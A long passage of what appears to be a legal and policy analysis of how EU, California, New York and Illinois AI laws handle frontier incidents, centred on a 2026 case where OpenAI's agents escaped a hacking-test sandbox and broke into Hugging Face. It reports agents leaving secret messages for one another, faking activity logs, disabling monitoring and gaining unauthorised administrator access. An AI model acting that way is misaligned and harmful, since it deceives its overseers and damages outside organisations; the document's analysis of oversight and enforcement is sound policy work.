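The Commission can fine providers itself, whereas the state attorneys general have to sue. Under *Article 101*, the maximum is 3% of the provider's worldwide turnover in the preceding financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with €20 billion in turnover could owe up to €600 million, compared with $1 million per violation in California. The Commission must find that the provider, intentionally or negligently, did one of the following:

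- infringed a relevant provision of the Act, such as the duty to report serious incidents;
- failed to comply with a request for information, or gave an incorrect, incomplete or misleading answer;
- failed to give access for an evaluation;
- failed to comply with a measure under Article 93.

Christoph gives a lower maximum fine, 1% of turnover or €7.5 million, for ignoring a request or refusing access. The consolidated text has no such lower maximum, so a developer that refuses to name the faulty software faces the same maximum fine as one that never reported the incident.

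Providers can contest these actions at several points. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 94* shows that the Act takes its general procedural rights from Article 18 of the EU's market-surveillance regulation, Regulation 2019/1020. Under that article, an authority must state the exact grounds for a measure and explain how to appeal. It must also let the company respond before it imposes the measure, normally allowing at least ten working days. In an emergency, the authority can act first but must hear the company as soon as possible afterwards.

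Before fining a provider, the Commission must send it preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written response of up to 50 pages, not counting annexes. The provider can then see the documents mentioned in the findings, with other companies' secrets removed. The Commission normally has five years from the conduct to impose a fine. Each request for information or invitation to a structured dialogue restarts the five-year period, but the total cannot exceed ten years, not counting time spent in court. The Court of Justice of the European Union can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

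### Inspections and public warnings

The articles on general-purpose models don't let the Commission question employees or enter a company's offices, as Orrick's *The EU AI Act* pointed out in 2025. Its powers over AI *systems* are broader. A system is the product people use, such as a chatbot, while the model is the component that generates its answers. The AI Office supervises a system if the same company or group built both the system and its model. When inspecting such a system, it can visit the provider's premises and interview anyone under investigation, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. ChatGPT would be an obvious candidate for such an inspection, since OpenAI builds it on its own models. These powers would be harder to apply to an incident that took place entirely inside a company's research environment.

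Articles 90 to 93 don't expressly authorize the AI Office to warn the public about a dangerous model or to alert other providers, and the Omnibus didn't add such a power to them. The Commission can still make public statements, because a public body doesn't usually need special permission to speak. But it must protect trade secrets and other confidential information it obtains from companies, which may include the details that would make a warning useful.

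Market-surveillance law is more helpful for AI systems. Regulation 2019/1020 lets authorities require a company to alert users who are at risk, and requires authorities to publish information they consider relevant to protecting users. Before the Omnibus, Article 75 of the AI Act gave the AI Office all the powers of a market-surveillance authority over systems whose developer had also built the underlying model. The Omnibus rewrote that article and made the AI Office the only supervisor of these systems. If the older powers survived the rewrite, the AI Office could make OpenAI warn ChatGPT's users about a dangerous fault. Even then, it couldn't use those powers to warn Anthropic or Google about a weakness in OpenAI's internal monitoring, because the regulation protects a product's users, not its maker's competitors.

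### The requests of August 2026

The Commission used its new powers within a month. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first requests to 24 August 2026. Mondaq gives 29 August, but Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* had already reported them on 26 August, so 24 August is more likely.

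The requests fell into two groups. One went to some of the developers of the most advanced models and concerned safety and security. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, told Euractiv that the Commission wanted to know how companies stop people, or AI itself, from stealing a model. It also asked how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with safety recommendations from outsiders, and how they monitor a model once the public can use it. She didn't name the recipients, but said not every provider had received a request, because the Commission had been in close contact with some of them for months.

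The other group of requests went to more than 30 companies and concerned copyright. The Commission chose developers that hadn't published the required summary of their training data or hadn't answered its informal questions. These requests were unrelated to incidents, which confirms that the Commission can use Article 91 for other purposes too.

Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers in the EU, reports that the document was titled "Simple request for information". The title matters because in EU competition law a company doesn't have to answer a simple request unless the Commission demands the information by formal decision, although the Commission can fine it for a misleading reply. According to Mondaq, the AI Act now makes the same distinction for AI systems that the AI Office supervises.

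Article 91 doesn't make that distinction for models. Under it, the provider "shall supply the information requested", and Article 101 allows a fine for failing to do so. The August requests therefore appear to have been binding, despite their title. Euractiv reported that if a company doesn't answer, the Commission can send a second request, after which the company risks a fine. Neither article requires a second request, so sending one appears to be the Commission's choice rather than a right that companies can insist on.

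In October, Virkkunen publicly linked information requests to particular companies. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had received requests about incidents that summer in which their models broke into other organizations' systems. According to a summary in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), the AI Office had found that the documents the companies volunteered were insufficient. These may well be the August requests, since the subjects Virkkunen listed (security, external evaluation and monitoring) are the same.

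If so, the requests followed incidents that the AI Office already knew about. According to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*, an official said on 31 July that both companies had briefed the Commission before going public. The official added that the Commission would "see also if we need to follow up more formally". The formal requests came less than four weeks later.

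*'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) describes the AI Office as investigating the two companies. That is accurate in that the Office is asking them questions, but a request for information doesn't open the formal proceedings that can end in a fine. By early December 2026, no evaluation, requested measure or fine resulting from the requests appears to have become public, and neither do the companies' answers. Outsiders therefore can't yet tell whether the AI Office learned more from the requests than it had from the companies' voluntary disclosures.

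### Whether the AI Office has enough staff

Christoph argued in May 2026 that the AI Office had far too few people for its job. He said the unit that oversees models with systemic risk was small and the pool of independent evaluators able to test frontier models even smaller. He cited a report by the think tank Pour Demain, which found the office's projected staffing and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 staff by 2030 to supervise general-purpose models. He also warned that the Omnibus would give the office more AI systems to supervise.

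The Commission has since hired more people. At the end of July, AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026) reported that it was expanding the AI Office by 38 people, who would begin monitoring AI companies. That is just under a quarter of the number Pour Demain recommended, on top of the staff already there. The Commission also appointed a lead scientific adviser, Professor Abate, who researches the safety, verification and control of AI-enabled systems, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. In its answers for companies, the Commission says the AI Office has established the "structures and competencies" it needs.

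The August requests only partly support the Commission's position. They show that the office can send questions to dozens of companies within weeks of gaining its powers. Checking the answers is harder, particularly when a company describes its own security in hundreds of pages, and fully evaluating a model would take far more specialist work.

Outside experts could do some of this, but the Commission must consider whether an expert has had a contract with any model provider in the previous 12 months. The precaution is sensible, but many people who can test frontier models have recently done so for the companies that build them. The criticism is therefore strongest for evaluations, and the power to request risk-reduction measures depends on those. Even so, the AI Office is much better staffed than New York's DIGIT.

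### The hypothetical report in the EU

The developer in the hypothetical case might not have to report to the AI Office, because the model's deception harmed nobody. The Code's five-day deadline for serious cybersecurity breaches would be relevant if the model had copied its own weights or broken into another company's computers, but it did neither.

The AI Office could still learn of the incident from New York's DIGIT, which is free to share the report that the developer filed there, or from an employee using the whistleblower tool. The AI Office would probably begin with an informal conversation. If that failed, the Commission could formally ask how the model avoided monitoring, which software was at fault and whether the model was still running. Of the four jurisdictions, the EU has the most direct route to the name of the software, because the Commission can ask for it without a new rule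 or a suspected violation.

The developer's best objection would be that the model was never on the EU market. Article 2 of the AI Act, reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), covers providers "placing on the market general-purpose AI models in the Union". The objection fails if European customers already use the model, but it is much stronger if the company has kept the model for internal work. According to the Act's preamble, a model used purely for internal processes doesn't count as being on the market, provided those processes aren't essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights.

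The Commission could answer that the company sells other models in the EU, that the same monitoring software protects them, and that Article 55 covers risks arising from a model's development as well as its use. These points should justify questions about the released models, but it is less clear that they would let the AI Office test the unreleased one.

If the model were on the EU market and an evaluation showed that it regularly deceived its overseers, the Commission could request better monitoring or, if the danger were great enough, the model's withdrawal. Withdrawal would stop the company from supplying the model in the EU, but it is unclear whether it would stop the company's staff in California from using it.

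The Commission could also ask every other provider of a systemic-risk model whether it uses the faulty software and how it has protected itself. Article 91 would allow these requests because each would concern the recipient's own duty to keep its models secure. The requests would also serve as private warnings, although they would have to avoid revealing the first developer's secrets. The Commission couldn't send such a request to the company that makes the software unless that company also provides a general-purpose model.

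## July to November 2026: what authorities did after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. Agents, which are AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own, escaped the isolated test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. About 700 agents took part, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. Hugging Face detected the intrusion, shut it down and disclosed it on 16 July. On 21 July OpenAI announced that its models were responsible. No injuries have been reported.

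California's SB 53 was the only state frontier AI law in force at the time. California's attorney general has since sued OpenAI, but his case seems to rest on much older laws, as do the other steps American authorities are known to have taken.

### Whether SB 53 required OpenAI to report the attack

SB 53 gives frontier developers such as OpenAI 15 days to report a critical safety incident to Cal OES. The attack involved both GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable model that OpenAI hadn't released, according to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. The law isn't limited to released models, so OpenAI had to report the attack if it fitted any of the law's four categories of critical safety incident.

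Three of the categories don't apply. Unauthorized access to a model's weights and loss of control both count only if someone is killed or injured, so OpenAI's clear loss of control over its agents is not enough. The category for harm from a catastrophic risk covers autonomous cyberattacks, but the reported harm to Hugging Face is far below its threshold.

Deception of the developer is harder to rule out, because it doesn't require harm. The agents seem to have deceived OpenAI. METR, a research nonprofit that investigated the attack with OpenAI's permission, found that the agents had left secret messages for one another and faked parts of their activity logs, Mission Local reported. Staff rely on those logs to see what agents have done, so faking them looks like an attempt to subvert monitoring.

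The law's exclusion for safety evaluations appears only in the deception category and covers only evaluations designed to bring out deception. KQED therefore reads it too broadly when it reports that the law "expressly excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running". OpenAI's test was meant to measure hacking. The company could argue that it had switched off the models' safety filters and told them to hack, and that a test like this encourages models to get around whatever is in their way. The state would probably still win this point, because OpenAI hadn't told the models to leave the test environment or attack another company, and faking logs isn't part of an ordinary hacking test.

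It is less clear whether the agents' conduct demonstrated materially increased catastrophic risk, which the deception category also requires. Hundreds of agents coordinated an attack that no human directed, and OpenAI called it a "warning shot", according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026). OpenAI could argue that the agents were looking for the answers to a test rather than trying to cause damage, and that the models it sells have their filters switched on. The second argument is weak because SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk includes risks from building and using a model inside the company.

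OpenAI therefore had a plausible reason not to report the attack, but the argument for reporting it is stronger than state officials have suggested. New York and Illinois use the same four categories, so it would have been just as unclear whether OpenAI had to report the attack under their laws.

Earlier bills would have applied more clearly. The July 2025 draft of SB 53 required developers to report any deception outside a test and any loss of control that caused property loss. Hugging Face could have cited the cost of dealing with the intrusion as such a loss. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both SB 53 and the vetoed SB 1047, told Mission Local that he believes SB 1047 would have covered the attack.

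A later discovery may fit the deception category better. In early October, OpenAI reported that agents it was using internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring, according to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). Ordinary internal use isn't an evaluation, so the exclusion wouldn't apply. OpenAI would still have had to decide whether the agents had used deception and whether catastrophic risk had materially increased. The case is close to the hypothetical report discussed in earlier sections. No public record shows whether OpenAI reported it to Cal OES.

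### What Cal OES did

Jonathan Snow, deputy director of Cal OES's Homeland Security Division, testified at an Assembly hearing on 10 August that the Hugging Face attack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting, according to Mission Local. METR didn't publish its findings until late August, so Snow may not have known that the agents had faked their logs.

A Cal OES spokesperson also told Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". That is true, but it doesn't explain why this incident wasn't reportable. Snow's testimony wouldn't bind a court or the attorney general, but OpenAI would quote it if the attorney general sued over the missing report.

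OpenAI may have filed a report anyway. KQED noted that a spokesperson told Bloomberg the company had communicated with law enforcement and other government authorities about the attack, and those authorities may have included Cal OES. But no report has become public, nor has any referral or request for more information from Cal OES.

Outsiders can't check, because incident reports are confidential and Cal OES's annual summary must be anonymous. Even the legislators responsible for the subject seem to know little. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy and consumer protection committee, said at the hearing, "It's unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53."

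If OpenAI did not file a report, Cal OES had nothing to review or pass on. The rest of the government's response came from officials who read about the attack in the news.

### Letters, subpoenas and inquiries, August to October

| 2026 | Authority | Step | Legal basis | Force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 August | 15 state attorneys general, led by Iowa's | Letter telling OpenAI to preserve records | The prospect of legal action | Courts can punish a company that destroys evidence |
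| 24 August | Alabama's attorney general | Subpoena | State consumer-protection law | Binding if a court enforces it |
| September | US Senate | Inquiry | Congress's power to investigate | Voluntary unless a committee issues a subpoena |
| September | California's attorney general | Investigation and subpoena, announced separately | State law on investigative subpoenas | Binding if a court enforces it |
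| 30 September (confirmed) | Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | Industry-wide probe | Probably the federal ban on unfair or deceptive practices | Depends on the type of demand |

The attorneys general told OpenAI to keep every record of the breach, including any notes its agent had left "for future versions of itself" about escaping the company's controls (Stan, 2026, *15 states put OpenAI on notice over the Hugging Face hack*). Iowa's attorney general, Brenna Bird, led the coalition, and Reuters named Alabama, Arkansas, Texas and Utah among its members. None of these five states appears to have a law requiring developers to report frontier AI incidents.

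A preservation letter tells a company that a legal case may follow, but doesn't require it to hand anything over. If relevant records disappear after that notice, a judge can impose sanctions or let a jury assume that the records would have hurt the company. The letter is a useful first step after an AI incident because a developer may otherwise delete old logs or replace the model involved before investigators ask for them.

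Alabama moved from preserving evidence to demanding it within three weeks. Its attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI to find out whether the company's practices had violated the state's consumer-protection laws (Gold, 2026, *OpenAI subpoenaed by Alabama attorney general over Hugging Face hack*). The state didn't need to show that the attack had hurt anyone in Alabama to issue the subpoena, but it will need a connection to Alabama's consumers to bring a case. OpenAI, which is based in San Francisco, could ask a court to narrow the subpoena on that ground. On the day of the subpoena, the European Commission sent its first requests for information under the AI Act.

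In September Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry into the breach, according to Axios. Congress can investigate almost anything it might legislate on, so a senator can justify questions about a company's internal testing more easily than an attorney general can. But a senator's letter has no legal force. If the company ignores it, the senator needs a committee to issue a subpoena. Congress also can't fine a company for careless testing. Mission Local wrote in September that members of Congress had demanded key records from OpenAI "to little avail".

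A senior official at the FTC, which enforces federal consumer-protection law, told Reuters on 30 September that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers over the dangers their technology might pose to consumers. Alabama had issued its subpoena five weeks earlier, so Reuters' description of the FTC probe as the first official US enforcement action to examine rogue AI agents holds only for the federal government.

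The FTC can demand documents when it investigates suspected violations. It can also order companies to answer questions for a general study of an industry, without suspecting any of them of breaking the law. It isn't clear which power the FTC is using. A general study would let it compare how several companies contain their agents, but such studies usually lead to a published report rather than a penalty.

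Neither Alabama nor the FTC appears to have published anything it has learned. Most of what the public knows about the results of these inquiries comes from California.

### California's investigation

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced a formal investigation in early September. He said his office had been "engaged with this incident since the start", according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which summarizes reporting by Politico. He also said he was watching whether AI companies complied with the state's consumer protection, antitrust, data security, privacy and civil rights laws. TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures* reported that he told a conference that month that his office was examining Anthropic as well as OpenAI.

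Bonta also had leverage that most attorneys general lacked. When he cleared OpenAI's plan to restructure in 2025, he signed a binding agreement in which the company committed to security measures, including an internal committee to review the safety and security of each model. If OpenAI broke the agreement, Bonta might be able to enforce it without relying on any AI law.

Bonta's office announced on 1 October that it had issued an investigative subpoena, though the Los Angeles Times reports that the office served it in September. California's subpoena statute covers violations of any law, so Bonta didn't need a referral from Cal OES or a suspected breach of SB 53.

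During the investigation, OpenAI told the California Attorney General's Office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times in testing, according to the office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, which opened the later lawsuit. The state says this is more than OpenAI had disclosed publicly and more than outside researchers had found, according to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026).

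Bonta has described the Hugging Face attack as "only one of 80 known incidents". The 80 incidents are cases in which OpenAI admitted losing control. *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (International Business Times UK, 2026) points out that the company reported them itself and that they are not 80 separately confirmed cyberattacks. Some may have been minor. The state says it can't tell how serious the problem is because OpenAI won't give it the details.

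The California Attorney General's Office alleges that OpenAI "thwarted" the investigation by refusing to provide detailed information about all the incidents it knew of. The office says the company answered its subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders, which described selected incidents in general terms. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with the office and will continue to.

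There is no public sign that Bonta asked a court to enforce the subpoena. He may have decided a lawsuit would be a better way to get the records, since it lets the state demand documents and question witnesses under a judge's supervision. But a lawsuit gives OpenAI many chances to object and delay.

### The lawsuit of 16 November

On 16 November, in San Francisco Superior Court, Bonta sued the OpenAI Foundation, OpenAI Group PBC and up to 100 others whom the state may name later. The California Attorney General's Office argues that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. It says that in the weeks before the attack, OpenAI ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped and were misusing other people's computers. No court has ruled on these allegations.

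The state also points to other incidents, including intrusions at RubyGems, which distributes software to programmers, and at a German website, as well as activity affecting the Wikimedia Foundation (Stanciuc, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents*). Agents also allegedly gained administrator access to OpenAI's own systems, including the one that stores its passwords and keys. The state says OpenAI has warned dozens of other organizations that its agents entered their systems, and that some agents reached employee records containing names, birth dates and addresses.

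The first claim is under California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Consumer-protection law can be hard to apply to an incident inside a company's research environment, because no customer was involved. Bonta deals with this partly by alleging that OpenAI misled the public when it said that it monitored its models closely and tested them in secure environments. He also alleges that OpenAI failed to follow its internal policies.

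To win on this point, the state would have to show that the statements were likely to deceive people. After the attack, OpenAI acknowledged that it hadn't monitored its agents in ways its own researchers considered important, NPR reported, and that admission may help the state. OpenAI could reply that it had described its general approach and never promised that no agent would escape, so the exact wording of each assurance will matter.

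The second claim is public nuisance, a much older idea that lets the state act against a condition that harms a community or a considerable number of people, such as polluted water. Bonta argues that OpenAI's testing endangers any computer connected to the internet, and that this danger outweighs the social value of unsafe tests. He doesn't have to prove that OpenAI misled anyone to win on this claim.

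The nuisance claim is less predictable. OpenAI could argue that its agents harmed particular organizations, not the public, and that those organizations can sue for themselves. It could also argue that a risk of future attacks isn't yet a nuisance. The state's best reply is that the attacks have happened more than once, against very different targets, and that nobody outside OpenAI can know which computer will be next. The more of the 80 incidents involved outside systems, the stronger this reply is.

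### What the state wants from OpenAI

Bonta's most important request is for an injunction. It would force OpenAI to set up monitoring systems and secure testing environments, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026). If the court grants it, California will have changed how a frontier developer tests its models, which Cal OES has no clear power to do under SB 53. But the state has to persuade a judge first, and a full trial could take years. To get a preliminary injunction in the meantime, the state would have to show that it is likely to win and that waiting would be dangerous.

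Bonta also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct and to pay civil penalties of $2,500 per violation. International Business Times UK reports that the penalty would apply to each defendant separately. If the court counted each of 80 losses of control as one violation, the two named defendants would owe $400,000 in total, less than half the maximum for a single violation of SB 53. The total could be far larger if the court instead counted one violation for each person who saw a misleading statement.

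Surprisingly, Bonta doesn't seem to have made a claim under SB 53. The complaint's title cites only the Unfair Competition Law and the nuisance section of the Civil Code, and International Business Times UK describes two claims, neither under SB 53. The unfair competition claim might still use SB 53 indirectly, because a breach of another statute can count as an "unlawful" business practice. But news reports mention a penalty of $2,500, not the $1 million that O'Melveny gives as the maximum under SB 53.

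Bonta hasn't publicly explained this choice, but there are several likely reasons. A claim that OpenAI should have reported the attack would conflict with Snow's testimony. A claim that OpenAI broke its own safety framework would require a specific promise in the published version, which may not include the internal policies Bonta mentions. SB 53 also forbids misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but it excuses reasonable statements made in good faith. Bonta can avoid an argument over that exception by using the Unfair Competition Law. He could also try to add an SB 53 claim later if OpenAI's records reveal a clear violation.

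### OpenAI's response and the state of the case

OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told CBS News (*California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*) that the state seemed to be singling out the company for a problem all the major AI developers had found. He told the Associated Press that the company had since published detailed technical and independent reports on the attack, strengthened its safeguards, and created a framework for identifying agents that act against its instructions or goals.

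Pusateri has a point about other companies. Anthropic and Meta have also found that their AI systems broke into places they shouldn't have, which might persuade a judge that the problem is hard to solve. But this doesn't rebut the allegation that OpenAI misled the public about its own testing, and a company usually can't defend itself by showing that its competitors did the same thing.

The independent reports also help OpenAI less than they appear to. According to Mission Local, OpenAI limited METR and Redwood Research to investigating the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, although it acknowledged detecting irregular activity in May. The investigators agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how effectively it had responded, which are the questions Bonta's lawsuit raises.

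On 12 November four advocacy groups, including Public Citizen, also sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX in the same court. In the Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), they rely on the same statute as Bonta and cite incidents involving several companies' agents, such as a false report to the Philadelphia police. Private groups can ask for an injunction under this law, but only public prosecutors can collect civil penalties.

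No court had ruled on the state's allegations by 17 November, and none appears to have done so by early December. Bonta's office is still asking anyone with relevant information to come forward, which could include OpenAI's employees. The state accuses the company of discouraging them from speaking up about safety.

### The intrusion in Australia

Among other incidents in its lawsuit, California alleges that OpenAI's models accessed non-public data on Australian government websites in June 2026, a month before the Hugging Face attack. The Irreplaceable Education Fund and its fellow plaintiffs describe unauthorized access to a government healthcare database, citing press reports from 23 September, about three months after the June incident.

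Australian officials had little reason to expect a warning from California. SB 53 probably didn't require OpenAI to report the intrusion, for the same reasons that it may not have required a report on the Hugging Face attack. Even if OpenAI had filed a report, the law doesn't list foreign governments among those who may receive it. Cal OES could have told a federal agency, which might then have contacted Australia.

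New York's law will be more useful in such a case because DIGIT can send reports to any "governmental entities", which could include Australian ones. But the developer would first have to decide that the intrusion was reportable. Until a law requires developers to notify the victims of intrusions by their agents, a foreign government has to detect the intrusion itself or rely on the developer to admit it.

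California can also get answers from OpenAI more easily than Australia can. The company has its headquarters and many of its records in California, where a court can order it to produce those records. An Australian authority could question OpenAI about its business in Australia, but it might need help from American courts to get logs kept in the United States.

### What came from general law and what came from AI law

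As far as is publicly known, American authorities have obtained information from OpenAI only through general law or the company's cooperation. The figure of 80 losses of control and the redacted messages both came from the attorney general's inquiry. SB 53 has produced no known incident report, referral or penalty in connection with the attack. The European Commission used a frontier AI law to send OpenAI binding questions, but the answers are not public.

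A defender of SB 53 could say that the Legislature meant the law for catastrophes and that the attack wasn't one. The law's incident reports are also confidential and can be as short as a few sentences. People learned far more from OpenAI's public account of the attack than they would have from a report to Cal OES.

But general law worked here only because the attack became public. Hugging Face noticed the intrusion and disclosed it before OpenAI had connected it to its own test, and OpenAI could hardly stay silent once it had. The attorneys general then knew whom to question. Nothing prompted them to ask about incidents that no victim had noticed or disclosed. California learned of more than 80 losses of control only because it was already investigating one of them.

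## Public warnings and advisories to other developers

OpenAI told California's attorney general that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times. Other companies run similar tests, and the details of those incidents might have shown them what to check in their own systems. But none of the three state AI laws expressly lets an authority warn other developers, or the public, about a hazard that an incident revealed.

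Officials can pass incident reports on only to governmental bodies. Under the New York State Senate text, DIGIT may consider "the need for coordinating with other governmental agencies or other entities" when it decides whether to send a report. Those entities could include a rival developer, but the clause makes coordination a reason to send a report to a government and doesn't add companies to the list of recipients.

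DIGIT might be able to make developers issue the warnings themselves. Its rulemaking section covers publication as well as reporting requirements, so a rule could require a developer to publish a short account of any weakness that other companies may share. The section also mentions "sharing plans and protocols". If that means plans for sharing information, DIGIT could make developers decide in advance how to alert one another. But the phrase could also mean that a company must share its own safety plans with DIGIT.

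### What the annual reports will contain

The only regular account of incidents that the three laws require is an annual report from the agency.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| First report due | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2028 | 1 January 2029 |
| Contents | Anonymized, aggregated information about incidents the agency has reviewed | The same, plus anything else relevant to frontier model safety and any recommended changes to the law | As in New York |
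| Recipients | Legislature and governor | Governor, legislative leaders and senior members of two committees | Legislature and governor |
| Longest wait after discovery | About 54 weeks | About a year | About two years for the first report |

Suppose a developer discovers an incident on 18 December 2026 and uses all 15 days that California allows. Its report reaches Cal OES on 2 January 2027, a day after the first annual report is due. The next annual report that could cover the incident is due on 1 January 2028, 379 days after the discovery.

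The wait could be longest in Illinois, where the law takes effect in January 2027 but the first annual report isn't due until two years later, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. New York's law requires reports "beginning" on 1 January 2028. California's SB 53 uses the same word, and the state's official schedule, California Agency Reports' *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, lists 1 January as the deadline. If DIGIT read the word more loosely, it could publish New York's first report later in 2028.

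All these figures assume that officials review each incident before the next report is due, and no state sets a deadline for the review.

The agencies must also leave out anything that would compromise public safety, national security, or a developer's trade secrets or cybersecurity. If the shared software in the hypothetical case were still faulty when the annual report came out, naming it could expose the developer that reported the incident to attack. The agency would then have to omit the software's name, which is what other developers most need to know. It could probably name the software after a repair, but by then many developers would have heard about the problem from the software's maker.

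New York and Illinois officials could still include a general lesson, such as advice to keep a second, independent log of what a model does. California's law provides only for anonymized, aggregated information. If Cal OES reported only that it had reviewed one case of deception during internal use, a competitor would have almost nothing to act on.

California's first report may not count the Hugging Face attack, because a Cal OES official testified that the attack didn't meet the reporting threshold.

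### Warnings that authorities issued in 2026

Public bodies can usually issue a non-binding warning without a special legal power. The rules on what must be left out apply only to the annual reports, so an agency could include more in an urgent advisory, provided it respected general trade secret law. Cal OES runs the California Cybersecurity Integration Center, which shares warnings about cyber threats with public bodies and private organizations.

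Authorities issued several warnings and requests about AI in 2026. None created a new legal duty.

| Date | Issued by | Addressed to | Main request |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 April | Security agencies of the US, UK, Australia, Canada and New Zealand | Organizations using AI agents in critical infrastructure and defense | Introduce agents gradually and keep reassessing the risks |
| 21 May | New York's Department of Financial Services | Security chiefs of banks, insurers and other regulated companies | Prepare for models that find software vulnerabilities quickly |
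| 10 September | The same department | The companies it regulates | Improve cybersecurity risk assessments |
| 17 September | New York's attorney general | Workers at AI companies | Report dangerous or illegal conduct |
| 16 October | Three US federal agencies | Organizations that train and test advanced agents | Contain agents and plan for losing control of them |
| 13 November | FBI | Organizations with systems exposed to the internet | Defend against an AI hacking tool called ARTEX |
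| 30 November | CISA | Governments and critical infrastructure organizations | Reduce exposure, improve detection and rehearse responses |

*US, Allies Issue Joint Guidance on Agentic AI System Security* (Edwards, 2026) describes the April guidance, which came before the Hugging Face attack and was mainly for organizations that use agents.

The Department of Financial Services, which houses DIGIT, has the most relevant experience in New York. Its May advisory warned that models able to find and exploit vulnerabilities at unprecedented speed would soon become more widely available, according to National Law Review's *NYDFS Issues Dual Guidance on Heightened Cybersecurity Threats, Frontier AI Risks*. Data Protection Report's *NYDFS issues guidance “in a heightened cybersecurity environment”* (2026) suggests that Anthropic's Mythos model partly prompted the advisory. The advisory isn't binding,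 but examiners may later ask a bank whether it considered the advice and recorded its reasoning.

The September letter mainly listed common failings in companies' risk assessments, such as outdated inventories, and asked companies to consider their dependence on shared vendors, according to Mondaq's *New York State Department Of Financial Services Issues New Guidance*. It gave frontier models as an example of a development that should prompt a company to update its assessment early.

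That example could still matter, because the department's cybersecurity regulation already requires a new assessment when a change in technology materially affects a company's cyber risk. National Law Review's *State Regulators Sharpen Focus on AI Risk Management and Supervision* notes that the letter identifies frontier models as a technology that may do this. A bank that ignored these models would find it harder to argue that the requirement didn't apply.

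DIGIT could use the same approach with AI developers. Under New York's law, it will have contact details for every large frontier developer that files the required disclosure statement, so it could write to all of them on the same day. The letter would only be advice, but if a developer's published safety framework promised to act on credible warnings about its monitoring and the developer ignored the letter, the attorney general could sue it for breaking that framework.

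The New York attorney general's alert asked workers for information and didn't describe a hazard that other companies could fix, although Legal 500 calls it an "industry alert". *NY AG Seeks Tips From Workers On AI Firms' Unsafe Activity* (Gurrieri, 2026) dates it to 17 September.

### The FBI and CISA alerts on AI hacking tools

The November alerts show how specific a government warning can be, although they concerned people who deliberately use AI agents to attack others, not developers that lose control of their own agents.

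The FBI warned about ARTEX, an open-source program that uses AI models to automate hacking. Attackers had used it since at least August and in some cases gained privileged access in under three hours, according to The Vanguard USA's *FBI Warns ARTEX AI Agents Automate Cyberattacks*. The bureau said that one set of attacks on South Korean financial institutions exposed the personal information of about 67,000 people. It also listed the kinds of systems whose owners should act, including self-service portals and cloud infrastructure.

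ARTEX's developer withdrew the code on 8 October after reports of abuse, but other people had already copied it. An order to the developer would therefore have done little by November, while a warning could still help potential victims.

CISA said in its alert that ARTEX and similar tools let attackers move faster and reach more targets, but that the vulnerabilities they exploit are the same. It therefore gave mostly familiar advice to fix serious vulnerabilities, strengthen logins and divide networks so that an intruder can't reach everything. CISA also referred readers to a directive on security updates, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Warns of Agentic AI-Fueled Cyberattacks Against Federal Agencies*. The directive binds federal civilian agencies but not private companies.

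Other countries gave similar advice. Help Net Security's *ARTEX, Cairn and friends* (2026) reports that Ireland's National Cyber Security Centre suggested setting up decoys, because the tools favor speed over stealth and are likely to touch them.

### How other laboratories learned about the July attack

AI developers got their earliest detailed account of the Hugging Face attack from OpenAI. On 5 August its researchers spoke at Black Hat USA, a cybersecurity conference, about what they had found so far. Center for AI Safety's *OpenAI Agents’ Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* summarizes the talk:

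1. From May, agents in separate hacking tests found ways to leave messages for one another. This seems to have started when researchers failed to give a model a file it needed, and it tried to ask other models for it.
2. Some agents gained administrator access to OpenAI's internal systems. A change they made caused an outage on 4 July, which alerted the company.
3. OpenAI revoked the access, repaired the system and removed the messaging platform, but continued training the models.
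4. Within days the agents had built another message board. They then reached the internet and attacked Hugging Face.

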